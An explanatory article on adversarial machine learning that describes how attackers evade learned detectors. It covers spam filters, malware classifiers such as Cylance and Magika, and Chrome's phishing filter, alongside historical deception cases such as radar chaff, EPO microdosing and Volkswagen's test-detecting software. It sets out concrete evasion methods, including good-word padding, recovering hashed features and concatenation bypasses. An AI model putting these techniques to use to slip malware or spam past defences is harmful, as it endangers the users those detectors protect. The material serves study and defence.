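# How informed attackers evade machine-learned detectors

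## What does a learned detector rely on, and what does evasion mean?

A learned detector is a program that flags unwanted items, such as spam, malicious software, disguised vehicles or machine-written text, using patterns found in past examples rather than the hand-written expert rules that older detectors followed. The examples usually carry labels ("spam", "legitimate"), though some detectors learn from normal items alone and flag whatever differs from them. Evasion means changing an item so that a detector already in use misses it. Researchers study evasion as part of adversarial machine learning, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues define in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as the study of effective learning techniques "against an adversarial opponent". Spam filters were the field's first cases, and a very small filter is enough to show how evasion works.

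### From an item to a decision

Software first turns each item into a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature is any measurable property that the designers chose to record, such as whether a word occurs, how large a file is, or what outline a shape has. A property they did not record cannot affect the outcome. Detectors built for the same job can use very different features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared detectors of malicious PDF files. One of them records which of 6,087 "structural paths" (routes through the tree of objects inside a PDF) are present. Another uses 135 properties, including the file's size, creation date and author's name.

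Training then gives each feature a weight. For example, a toy filter might have four features: "prize" with a weight of +2.5, "click" with +1.5, "meeting" with −1.2 and "regards" with −0.9. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the words that occur in it, and the filter flags any message that scores above a threshold of 2.0.

| Words in the message | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
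| prize, click | 2.5 + 1.5 | 4.0 | flagged |
| prize, click, meeting | 4.0 − 1.2 | 2.8 | flagged |
| prize, click, meeting, regards | 2.8 − 0.9 | 1.9 | passes |

The sender of the message in the last row got it past the detector by adding two polite words. The message still contains the prize offer and the request to click.

Where would such weights come from? In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind when Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined it, each weight is the logarithm of a ratio:

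weight of a word = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of spam in the training examples that contains the word, and the bottom is the same share for legitimate mail. If the toy weights are natural logarithms, "prize" appeared about twelve times as often in spam as in legitimate mail, and "meeting" a little over three times as often in legitimate mail as in spam. Each of these is a regularity, meaning a link in the training examples between a feature and what the detector is looking for. Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if words occur independently of one another within each class. They don't, which is why the method is called "naive", but the filters still worked well.

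By the same arithmetic, if half of all mail is spam, the message that passed with a score of 1.9 has odds of nearly seven to one of being spam. The filter still lets it through because the threshold of 2.0 corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to one.

Designers set a high threshold for flagging because flagging a harmless item can do more harm than missing a harmful one. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while losing a legitimate message can be critical, and even a few such losses force people to go back to reading their spam folder. One early filter he cites required a spam probability of 0.999 to flag a message, a far stricter threshold than the one in the toy example.

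Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. At a threshold of 1.8, the toy filter would catch the altered message. It would also flag a school secretary's message that mentions the prize-giving and a meeting, gives a link to click and signs off with regards, because it has the same four features and therefore the same score. No threshold can separate two items with identical features. A detection rate is therefore close to meaningless without its false alarm rate, and Lowd and Meek fixed each filter's false alarm rate at 10% before comparing them.

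### Features the attack needs

An evasion must change the detector's answer while leaving the item able to do its job. The second requirement limits how much the attacker can change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observe in *Adversarial Classification* that a spammer will not alter his mail so much that it no longer sells anything.

In the toy case, that leaves the spammer plenty of room. "Meeting" and "regards" have negative weights because past spammers didn't bother to write like colleagues, but a spammer running a prize scam could do so. The spammer could also replace "click" with other words. The scam needs a lure and some way for the reader to respond, but the filter measures only words that used to accompany them.

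Tong and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if an attacker cannot change it alone without breaking the malicious function. In the detector with 6,087 features, they identified eight. Many of the features that best predicted malice resulted from what they call attacker "laziness", such as whether the PDF names an author, which anyone can fill in. A standard statistical method for picking the most useful features, set to keep eight, found only three of the conserved ones. This is to be expected, because the method picks features that separate malicious examples from benign ones, and the examples contain no information about which features an attacker could change without breaking the attack.

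Tong and colleagues tested a detector that was state of the art on ordinary files. Their automated attack inserted, deleted and swapped objects in 100 malicious PDFs while checking that the files still worked. The detector withstood the attack in 16% of cases. A later version, redesigned partly to resist mimicry, withstood it in 2%.

A detector built on the eight conserved features alone resisted that particular attack every time. On ordinary files, though, it missed 11% of the malicious ones at a false alarm rate of 4%, and other attacks designed with the conserved features in mind evaded it. The features an attack needs are few and often appear in harmless items too, as scripts do in PDFs, so a designer who wants accuracy will use features that attacks don't need.

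Some features that accompany attacks in a data set do not come from the attackers. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) cites a study by Mahoney and Chan of a standard data set for testing network intrusion detectors. Artefacts in that data could lead a detector to tell intrusions from normal traffic without using anything about the intrusions themselves.

Bayesian filters, which the four-word example illustrates, are still in use. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) describes one of them, the open-source SpamAssassin, as widely adopted. Newer filters are neural networks, which combine features in ways that no list of single-word weights can express; *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) covers six such designs. They also convert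 patterns in examples into a score, and they can fail badly too. In one test in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), accuracy fell from 88.96% to 13.86% after an attack altered about a fifth of the words. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered detection by commercial filters, including Gmail's. Like the toy attack, rephrasing keeps the request and changes the wording around it, but it does so throughout the message.

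### The assumption that an attacker breaks

Training picks the weights that make the fewest or least serious errors on past examples. Training this way makes sense only if future items come from the same source in the same proportions. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the training data and the data the detector later receives follow the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, the error rate on held-out past examples is a fair estimate of the future error rate.

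An informed attacker makes the distribution of future items depend on the detector. In Barreno and colleagues' formal version, the defender chooses a learning method, training produces a detector *f*, and the attacker then chooses a procedure that generates new items using whatever is known about *f*. Suppose the toy filter caught 95% of spam in a test on last year's mail. That figure may be correct for last year's mail, but that mail contains nothing like the message that scores 1.9, because nobody had a reason to write it before the filter existed.

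A detector that performs better on past examples can be easier to evade. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. At the same false alarm rate, a "maximum entropy" filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its weights were more extreme. On a scale where −1 is enough to get the median blocked spam message through, a single word could contribute as much as −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, against −0.13 in naive Bayes. When attackers could test messages on the filter first, nine words got half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, and 29 got it past naive Bayes.

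### Drift and poisoning

Mail also changes when nobody is attacking the detector. The word "Christmas" becomes much more common in spam late in the year. In April 2003, spammers sent large volumes of mail selling playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, then stopped, and the words specific to that campaign lost most of their value as predictors. Fawcett, who gives both examples, also estimated from two mail archives that the weekly share of spam in a single inbox could range from about 67% to 99%. This ordinary drift also breaks the stationarity assumption and can also make a detector less accurate.

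Drift and evasion differ in what causes the data to change. Dalvi and colleagues note that learning methods built for drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the detector. If loan scams replace prize scams because fashions change, the data has drifted, and it would have done so under any filter. Spammers who drop "prize" because the filter gives it a weight of +2.5 are evading the filter. A single week of mail might look the same in both cases, but the difference shows after retraining. After drift, the new weights fit the new mail until fashions change again, whereas an attacker tries to work around the new weights too.

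The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), places poisoning in training, where the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model, and evasion in deployment. Suppose the toy filter retrains each week on the mail its users receive. An attacker sends blatant spam stuffed with "meeting" and "regards". Users mark it as spam, the weights of both words rise above zero, and the filter starts to block office correspondence. Barreno and colleagues describe attacks of this type on SpamBayes, a real statistical filter, using messages packed with dictionary words. Even a weaker version raised false alarms to 10%, which they consider enough to make a filter unusable. The spammer benefits because users who switch off an unusable filter will see the spam.

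An attacker can also poison training before a spam campaign by sending harmless messages that contain the campaign's words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as innocent. In practice, evasion can have a similar effect, because a message that gets past the filter and that no user reports may enter the next round of training as an example of legitimate mail.

### What the attacker knows

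An attacker needs information to evade a detector. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already doing this. Choosing words by comparing public collections of ordinary English and spam worked far better. With the right collection, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either of the filters they tested, and the attacker didn't need to send any test messages.

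Researchers sort attackers by their access to the detector. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the detector, including its features, weights and training data. Against the toy filter, such an attacker reads the four weights and works out that the message is 2.0 over the threshold and that the two words with negative weights together subtract 2.1. An attacker with black-box access can only submit items and see the output, which may be a score or just a yes or no. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the features but not the weights.

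Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker always knows what the detector is for and must have some idea which changes could matter. For example, padding a program with code that never runs will do nothing against a detector that only monitors how programs behave. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. Barreno and colleagues likewise prefer to overestimate the attacker, and they assume the learning method is public knowledge. A defender who underestimates the attacker will get test results that overstate how well the detector resists real attacks.

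### Where the field came from

The research began with spam. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between filter and spammer as a game in which each side knows the other's parameters. The following year, Lowd and Meek published their study of added words, and their *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the classification on which later ones build. It sorts attacks by whether they influence training, whether they aim at particular items or at any that will serve, and whether they let harmful items through or make the system unusable. Many later papers date the field from 2014, when work on images altered too slightly for people to notice drew wide attention to neural networks. Biggio and Roli set out to correct that date in 2017, and *Adversarial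 Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) corrected it again. NIST goes back further and lists work by Kearns and Li in 1988 as an early case of evasion. But by Barreno and colleagues' account, Kearns and Li analysed an attacker who controls part of the training examples, which is poisoning, not evasion.

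## How did people hide from detection systems before machine learning?

People had been evading other kinds of detection systems for decades before computer scientists began to analyse attacks on learning programs. Those systems relied on radar operators, photo analysts, blood tests and laboratory instruments, and experts set most of the rules by hand. But like the toy spam filter, each system measured something that an informed opponent could often change.

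### Hiding the true and showing the false

In *Cheating*, Bell and Whaley (1982) drew on war, conjuring, sport and animal camouflage to sort these tricks into a scheme that writers on military deception still use. They define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and split it into hiding the true and showing the false, with three types of each. All six work by altering "characteristics", which are much the same as a learned detector's features.

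| Type | What the deceiver does to the characteristics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Conceals them or matches the background | A Soviet submarine bound for Cuba sails directly under a merchant ship, whose noise covers its own |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Adds new ones and removes old ones | An owner paints a fast black horse to pass as a slow white one |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Blurs them or adds alternatives | In 1944, General Patton's staff send movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of them real |
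| Mimicking (showing) | Copies those of something else | A hunter blows a duck call |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates new ones | An army sets out rubber tanks |
| Decoying (showing) | Offers a false alternative | A bird flutters away from her nest as if crippled |

Showing always involves some hiding, because anyone who displays something false must also conceal the truth. Hiding rarely involves showing.

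Bell and Whaley advise deceivers to alter as few characteristics as they can. A hat on a stick is enough to draw a rifleman's fire, since from a distance a hat may be all he can see. Similarly, a few heavily weighted words were enough to get spam past Lowd and Meek's filters.

### Metal strips over Hamburg, 1943

A radar set sends out radio pulses, and its operator watches a screen for echoes. A thin metal strip about half as long as the radio wave returns a very strong echo for its size. German Würzburg radars, which directed guns and night fighters, used waves about 53 centimetres long. The British knew these radars in detail because raiders had carried off parts of one from Bruneval, on the French coast, in February 1942. They cut strips to about half the Würzburg's wavelength and codenamed them Window.

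Britain then left the strips in storage. According to the RAF Museum's catalogue entry *Bundle of Window*, commanders feared that the Luftwaffe would copy the strips and blind British radar during its own raids. German scientists had developed the same device and held it back for the same reason. According to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*, both sides knew for over a year how to jam the other's radar this way but did not do it. By mid-1943 most German bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, so Britain had less to lose if Germany copied the strips.

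The Royal Air Force first dropped strips of radar-jamming foil on the night of 24 July 1943, over Hamburg. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the historian Alfred Price, who put the quantity at 40 tons, or 92 million strips. He estimated that the RAF would have lost fifty aircraft at the 6% loss rate normal for Hamburg, and that the strips saved 35 or more of them. The estimate assumes that this raid would otherwise have been typical, but the difference in losses is too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

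The bombers hadn't changed and were still on the screen, but they were among thousands of other echoes that looked like bombers. In the terms used for learned detectors, the strips caused so many false alarms that a true alarm was useless. The dictionary-stuffed messages had a similar effect on SpamBayes.

Radar foil is hard to place among the six types. Bell and Whaley class it as masking and compare it to the dust clouds that Mongol horsemen raised to hide their movements. By Bell and Whaley's own definitions, dazzling seems to fit better, because the Germans knew that bombers were there but couldn't tell where. The RAF Museum describes the foil's echo as similar to an aircraft's, which sounds like mimicking. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) raised this concern about the whole scheme. Whaley had sorted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into combinations of the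 types, but nobody had checked whether independent judges would sort them the same way.

Pappa and Dirie, in *Unlikely Bedfellows*, report from Whaley's unpublished papers that Bell and Whaley both considered masking and mimicking the most effective types, and that Whaley considered dazzling and decoying the least effective. These rankings came from their experience studying deception, not from measurements, and Window is a counterexample if it counts as dazzling. The scheme is more useful for describing deceptions than for predicting which will succeed.

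The Germans identified the trick almost at once but took longer to counter it. A catalogue entry at The National Archives records that by 28 July the British prime minister had received intercepted traffic that mentioned the use of "metal leaves" to confuse radio direction finding. German controllers had been using radar to steer each fighter towards a single bomber. Now observers plotted the bombers' course and controllers gave the fighters a running commentary, according to the memoirs of Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. The Luftwaffe also fitted its night fighters with a new radar whose much longer wavelength made the existing strips largely ineffective.

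On the night of 30 March 1944, the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, nearly 12%. That July, a German crew mistakenly landed a plane carrying one of the new radars at an English airfield, and the British cut longer foil strips to jam it. The British had also been right to fear that Germany would copy the strips. German bombers dropped them over England in early 1944, but by then Germany had too few bombers for it to matter much.

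### Mobile launchers in Iraq, 1991

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers built on large trucks. The US-led coalition hunted the launchers with satellites, radar aircraft and fighter patrols, looking for vehicles of the right shape and heat, crews setting up missiles, and the flash of a launch.

Iraqi officers had some idea of what their opponents could see, since the United States had given Iraq satellite intelligence during its war with Iran in the 1980s. They kept launchers under cover by day, moved them at night, cut the time each crew spent at a launch site and put out decoys. These measures required little equipment, but they may have reduced Iraq's firepower, because the rate of launches dropped after the first ten days or so, when the hunt was most intense.

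The Iraqis could not hide a launch, because a rising missile gives off a plume that a satellite can detect from orbit. In that respect, the plume is like the "conserved" features of a malicious PDF. So the crews tried to avoid detection in the minutes before and after launch. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on an idea from earlier research on route planning, that every path has a "last deceptive point" after which the traveller's goal is plain. In the paper's experiment, 69 people tried to guess where software agents were going as they moved across a map. Agents that moved ambiguously hid their goals better than honest ones, but the true goal still became clearer with every move. A Scud crew's last deceptive point was ignition, but the launcher was usually gone by the time an aircraft reached the spot.

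Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, probably more than Iraq owned. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official US study of the air campaign, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the reported kills were presumably decoys, trucks or other objects that looked similar from the air. Patrolling crews saw a launch on 42 occasions but could find the target well enough to drop a weapon on only eight of them. Unlike missing a launcher, destroying a decoy also left the coalition with a false record of success.

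Stanley (2006), in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, describes the American effort as haphazard and says relatively obsolete missiles changed the tempo of the whole air campaign. The United States responded by spending billions of dollars on precision weapons, surveillance systems and reconnaissance aircraft that could stay over an area for longer. Stanley, a US Air Force major, thought the technology had received enough attention but doctrine had lagged behind. His first recommendation was to combine constant surveillance with the ability to tell real targets from false ones before striking.

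### India's nuclear tests, 1998

Stanley also cites an Indian army chief of staff who concluded from the 1991 war that a country should not fight the United States without nuclear weapons. India had tested one device in 1974. In December 1995, American satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a satellite photograph to persuade them to stop, the story reached the newspapers, and India called off the test.

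The warning worked, but it also showed the Indians how sharp the pictures were and which signs of work at the site had caught the analysts' attention. *Scientific Intelligence*, a 1947 lecture by the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones that the CIA reprinted, states the general rule that it is hard to say much about an intelligence service's successes without giving a potential enemy something valuable. Jones had experience with both detection and evasion, having pressed for the use of Window against German radar.

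When India prepared to test nuclear weapons again in 1998, its army engineers tried to make the site look idle. According to Indian participants, they did most of the work at night and returned heavy vehicles to the same places before morning. They covered cables and excavated earth with sand and vegetation, and scientists visited in army uniform. This was mostly masking, with some repackaging. These precautions made the work slow and uncomfortable, and secrecy meant that only a few members of the government knew about the test. But the deception only had to last weeks, because India intended to announce the test anyway. Bell and Whaley note that most battlefield commanders also know their illusions need only be temporary.

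India set off three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. American officials learned of the first tests from the Indian government's announcement.

The CIA asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to review the May 1998 failure, and he put a good part of the blame on expectations. The party that had just won power in India had said openly that it favoured nuclear weapons, yet American analysts and policymakers assumed that it would weigh the drawbacks of testing as they would. Few people were watching the site closely. Among other things, Jeremiah recommended more analysts to study the pictures and outside experts to challenge the prevailing view. It remains unclear how much the camouflage contributed to India's success, which precautions mattered, or whether a more suspicious analyst would have seen through them.

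### Small doses of EPO and the athlete biological passport

Doping, unlike the military cases, has been studied in a controlled trial. The hormone erythropoietin, or EPO, makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. According to *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping*, skiing and cycling federations at first barred athletes from starting a race if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood.

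Athletes adapted to the ceiling on blood values. In the years after skiing expanded its blood tests, the average haemoglobin of elite cross-country skiers fell from an unusually high 16.2 grams per decilitre to a more normal 14.8. It then crept up again while the share of young red cells fell, which researchers tracking these values took as a likely sign of new doping methods.

The athlete biological passport, introduced in 2009, replaced the common ceiling with separate limits for each athlete. It relies mainly on the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and on a combined figure:

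OFF-score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of young red cells)

EPO raises the number of young red cells. When an athlete stops taking it, that number drops while haemoglobin stays high, so the OFF-score rises and can reveal doping that has already ended.

The passport's software starts from population figures and adjusts them to each athlete. In an example from the anti-doping guidelines, the software expects a haemoglobin value of 148 before any test and accepts anything from 124 to 172. After a first reading of 134, it moves the expected value about two thirds of the way towards that reading, to 138.6, and narrows the accepted range to 121 to 156. A second reading of 160 would fall outside this range, though it would have been accepted as a first reading. The software is in effect a small learned detector trained only on normal examples, all from one athlete.

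In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) gave ten men small injections of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The men were healthy and did regular endurance training, but none was an elite athlete. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10% on average, roughly what two bags of transfused blood would add. The passport software flagged none of them during the treatment.

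The software did flag one of the ten before he had received any EPO, because he had high haemoglobin and unusually few young red cells. It flags a series of readings if it is more extreme than 99.9% of those expected from clean athletes, and two other men's readings reached 99.88% and 99.87%. A threshold of 99.8% would have caught both, but also produced twice as many false alarms. The group was so small that the steady rise in haemoglobin was not statistically significant.

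The largest gap is that Ashenden and colleagues took no samples after the injections stopped, which is when the OFF-score rises. They thought the software would most likely have flagged the men in those weeks. They showed only that an athlete can take EPO for three months without abnormal readings during those months. They had raised the doses in steps while watching the men's blood values, as they thought a careful cheat would. In today's terms, this was an adaptive attack, designed against the particular detector under test.

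They also chose to give the software new readings once a month, about as often as professional cyclists gave samples. More frequent readings would have made detection harder. Each sample shifts the athlete's personal limits towards it, so if samples come too close together, the software comes to treat a slow, artificial rise as normal. A spam filter has the same problem when it retrains on mail it has wrongly let through.

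Later work suggests that smaller doses are harder to detect. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* describes a trial in which the passport identified 91.3% of cyclists who received EPO. The researchers expected it to identify fewer in practice, where doses are smaller and testers don't know when an athlete last took the drug. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* (Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè, 2022) reviewed 43 studies and found that the effects of very small doses are hard to distinguish from those of training at altitude. Abnormal readings may therefore not expose an athlete who dopes if altitude training could also explain them.

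Anti-doping researchers have responded by looking for other things to measure. *Comparison of Dried Blood Spot Sampling Methods for RNA‐Based Biomarker Measurement* covers two RNA markers in blood that respond to small doses and seem less sensitive to altitude. An August 2026 review, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, still calls this kind of doping a significant challenge to detect.

A detector that people can evade may still catch some of them and limit what the others gain. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 rule violations that the passport has helped to establish, and suggests that it has made athletes dope less heavily. Athletes who must keep to small doses lose some of the benefit of doping.

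### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators used to test a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory. The car's driven wheels sat on rollers while a driver followed a set schedule of speeds and instruments measured the emissions. Regulators published the schedule so that every manufacturer faced the same test. Volkswagen could therefore learn what the test measured from public information.

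Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests by checking the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test, a car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. At other times it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

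Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was being tested and cut emissions only then. The other evaders did not have quite this option, since the Indian engineers had to keep their site looking idle whenever a satellite might pass, and the men in the EPO trial always carried the evidence in their blood. The software was cheap to write and let Volkswagen sell diesels that it could not otherwise have made both legal and attractive to buyers, but exposure eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

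Emissions measurements on the road exposed the deception. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and reported in 2014 that two of them, both Volkswagens, exceeded the emissions limit by up to 35 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still exceeded the limit, and joined the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in threatening to withhold approval of the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

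### Where the comparison with learned detectors breaks down

In each of these cases the evader learned at least partly from the defender, through a captured radar, shared intelligence, a photograph meant as a warning or a published rule. The defenders who recovered did so mostly by measuring something new. The Luftwaffe changed its radar wavelength, and the car regulators tested cars on the road. A stricter threshold on the old measurement would have helped little against Window or Volkswagen, because the strips looked like bombers on radar and the cars really were clean in the laboratory. Much of this carries over to learned detectors, although the economics are very different.

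India's engineers had one attempt in 1995 and, when it failed, waited more than two years for another. An athlete who misjudges a dose may lose their career. Because failure had such serious consequences, these evaders had to find out in advance what the detector measured. Someone attacking a spam filter or malware detector can often skip that step. They can use a program to generate thousands of variants, submit them and keep those that pass, without needing to understand why.

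Successful evasions are also much easier to repeat in software. The RAF had to drop fresh foil on every raid. The passport sets different limits for every athlete, so a course of injections that goes unnoticed in one may be flagged in another. A file that gets past a detector on one computer will normally get past every identical copy of that detector, and copying the file takes almost no effort. Of the five cases, only Volkswagen's comes close to this, since the company could install the same software in millions of cars. Hiding physical objects still takes repeated work even when the detector is a learned one, as it does for armies hiding vehicles from AI-assisted surveillance in Ukraine.

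Spammers also have little reason to hold back a new trick. Britain and Germany held back their radar-jamming strips because each had radars that the other could jam by copying the idea, whereas a spammer has no spam filter to protect from rivals who copy the trick.

Spreading an evasion widely is risky for the attacker because defenders can collect more examples of it. The researchers in West Virginia could test Volkswagens without the company's help because the cars were on sale to anyone. Similarly, a mail provider that receives a million copies of an evasive message needs only a few users to report it. The provider can then retrain its filter and update it for everyone within hours, whereas the Luftwaffe needed months to build and install a new radar. But the sender can test new variants against the retrained filter just as quickly.

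## How do attackers find out what a detector responds to?

Attackers can learn what a detector responds to by testing variants of an attack, but some have easier methods. They can read a detector that its developer has published, or take apart a copy of one that runs on customers' computers. Other attackers have to infer this from the detector's outputs, from an imitation they train themselves, or from which of their attacks fail.

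### Published designs

Google's Magika is an open-source neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to help send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, suspected that Gmail ran the published version. They sent some files through Gmail and saw behaviour that matched the published model's, and the two models did have identical parameters. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to one part of Gmail's defences.

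With that access, the team could calculate which bytes of a file most affected Magika's output. Changing 13 bytes, in ways that should leave a file working, was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. The team, which included Google staff and had Gmail's permission, then sent a malicious PDF from one of its accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration with a file that popular antivirus scanners did not already recognise, and Gmail's other checks would stop many such files.

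### Examining a copy

Browser filters and antivirus programs usually run on the user's own machine, where anyone can inspect them. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had over a billion users. The filter combined 1,009 features into 2,130 scoring rules. Google had stored the features as hashes, which are scrambled codes that are hard to reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and check for a match, and the words and web addresses typical of phishing are not hard to guess. Liang and colleagues recovered about four fifths of the features within about 12 hours, and 84.8% of the rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter.

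### The Cylance case, 2019

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they could make it accept almost any malware. They had picked Cylance because it was well regarded and easy to download. One of them told SearchSecurity that the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

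Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers worked out what Cylance's malware detector responded to. The product's logs gave each file a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. The researchers learned much of the rest from patents, public talks and the program's code. The model used about 7,000 features, and a separate list of exceptions could overrule it for a few dozen families of programs. The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the approved programs, but that would have meant matching thousands of features, some extremely hard to change.

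The researchers later went back to the list for clues to what the model itself might classify as safe. One entry was a popular online game. They guessed that the model had wrongly flagged the game, that Cylance had added an exception to stop the false alarms, and that it had later retrained the model to classify the game as safe. If so, the model might also classify other files as safe when they shared content with the game.

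Adding content from a game to a well-known hacking tool raised its Cylance score from −852 to 999. The researchers also ran altered malicious files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped them. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger sample of 384 malicious files, the best version got 340 (88.54%) marked as benign.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which records software vulnerabilities, gives lower figures. Its note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass worked about 85% of the time for the researchers and 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests. The note does not explain the difference, and Cylance may have used different files. CERT/CC thought an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker with a copy of the product can test each file before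 using it and discard any that are detected, so a 50% success rate is enough.

Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, because it did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Cylance did consider it one, but denied that it was "universal". By 21 July Cylance had a fix that checked for tampering, looked for features with too much influence and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to check the business edition. CERT/CC expected that attackers would still be able to evade the model using the remaining features. Martijn Grooten, editor of the security publication Virus Bulletin, told Motherboard that he wasn't surprised, since making malware look like benign files is a known way to fool such a model.

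### Submitting items and watching the answers

An attacker can't inspect the inside of a detector that runs on someone else's server, but can often open an account and send it test items. These tests reveal much more if the detector returns scores rather than only a verdict. Suppose the toy spam filter showed its scores. A sender submits "prize, click" and sees 4.0, then adds "meeting" and sees 2.8, so "meeting" must have a weight of −1.2. The sender can find the weight of each further word with one more test.

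If the filter returns only "flagged" or "passes", both of those messages are flagged and the sender learns very little. The sender can learn more by finding a borderline message. Adding "regards" as well lowers the score to 1.9, and the message passes. The sender now knows that "regards" counts in a message's favour, and has two messages that differ by one word and fall on either side of the threshold. Adding any other word that counts against a message by more than 0.1 will get the passing message flagged again, so the sender can test words one at a time.

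In 2005 Lowd and Meek proved how far an attacker can get this way against a linear detector, meaning one that adds up weights as the toy filter does. Their attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one item that the detector flags and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive sales pitch, and a cost *a(x)* for each altered version *x*, which adds up the costs of all the changes. The aim is to get close to the cheapest version that passes:

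minimum cost = the smallest *a(x)* among all items *x* that the detector passes

Some features, such as file size, can take any value on a scale. For these, the attacker finds a borderline item and then moves one feature at a time until the detector's answer changes. The further a feature has to move, the smaller its weight. Each test can halve the range in which the tipping point lies, so a good estimate takes few tests. The easiest way to evade the detector is then to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort, because any other change would take more effort for the same drop in score. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets the attacker within any chosen margin of the minimum effort.

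Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder to work out. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the detector's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. But attackers don't need to know this about every word. They can start with a message that passes and make it more like the one they want to send, by undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, for as long as it still passes. When no such step is left, the message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to evade the detector, provided that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

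The tests are "few" in the sense that their number grows polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the features multiplies the tests by a roughly fixed factor, whereas trying every combination of words would double the work with each word added. The number can still be large in practice. Lowd and Meek simulated the attack on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages, 1,000 times for each filter and word list. The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and the worst run needed about 6.5 million. More than half of the evasions needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed over 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never found a borderline pair to start from (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and said that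 someone who knew about spam could manage with far fewer tests.

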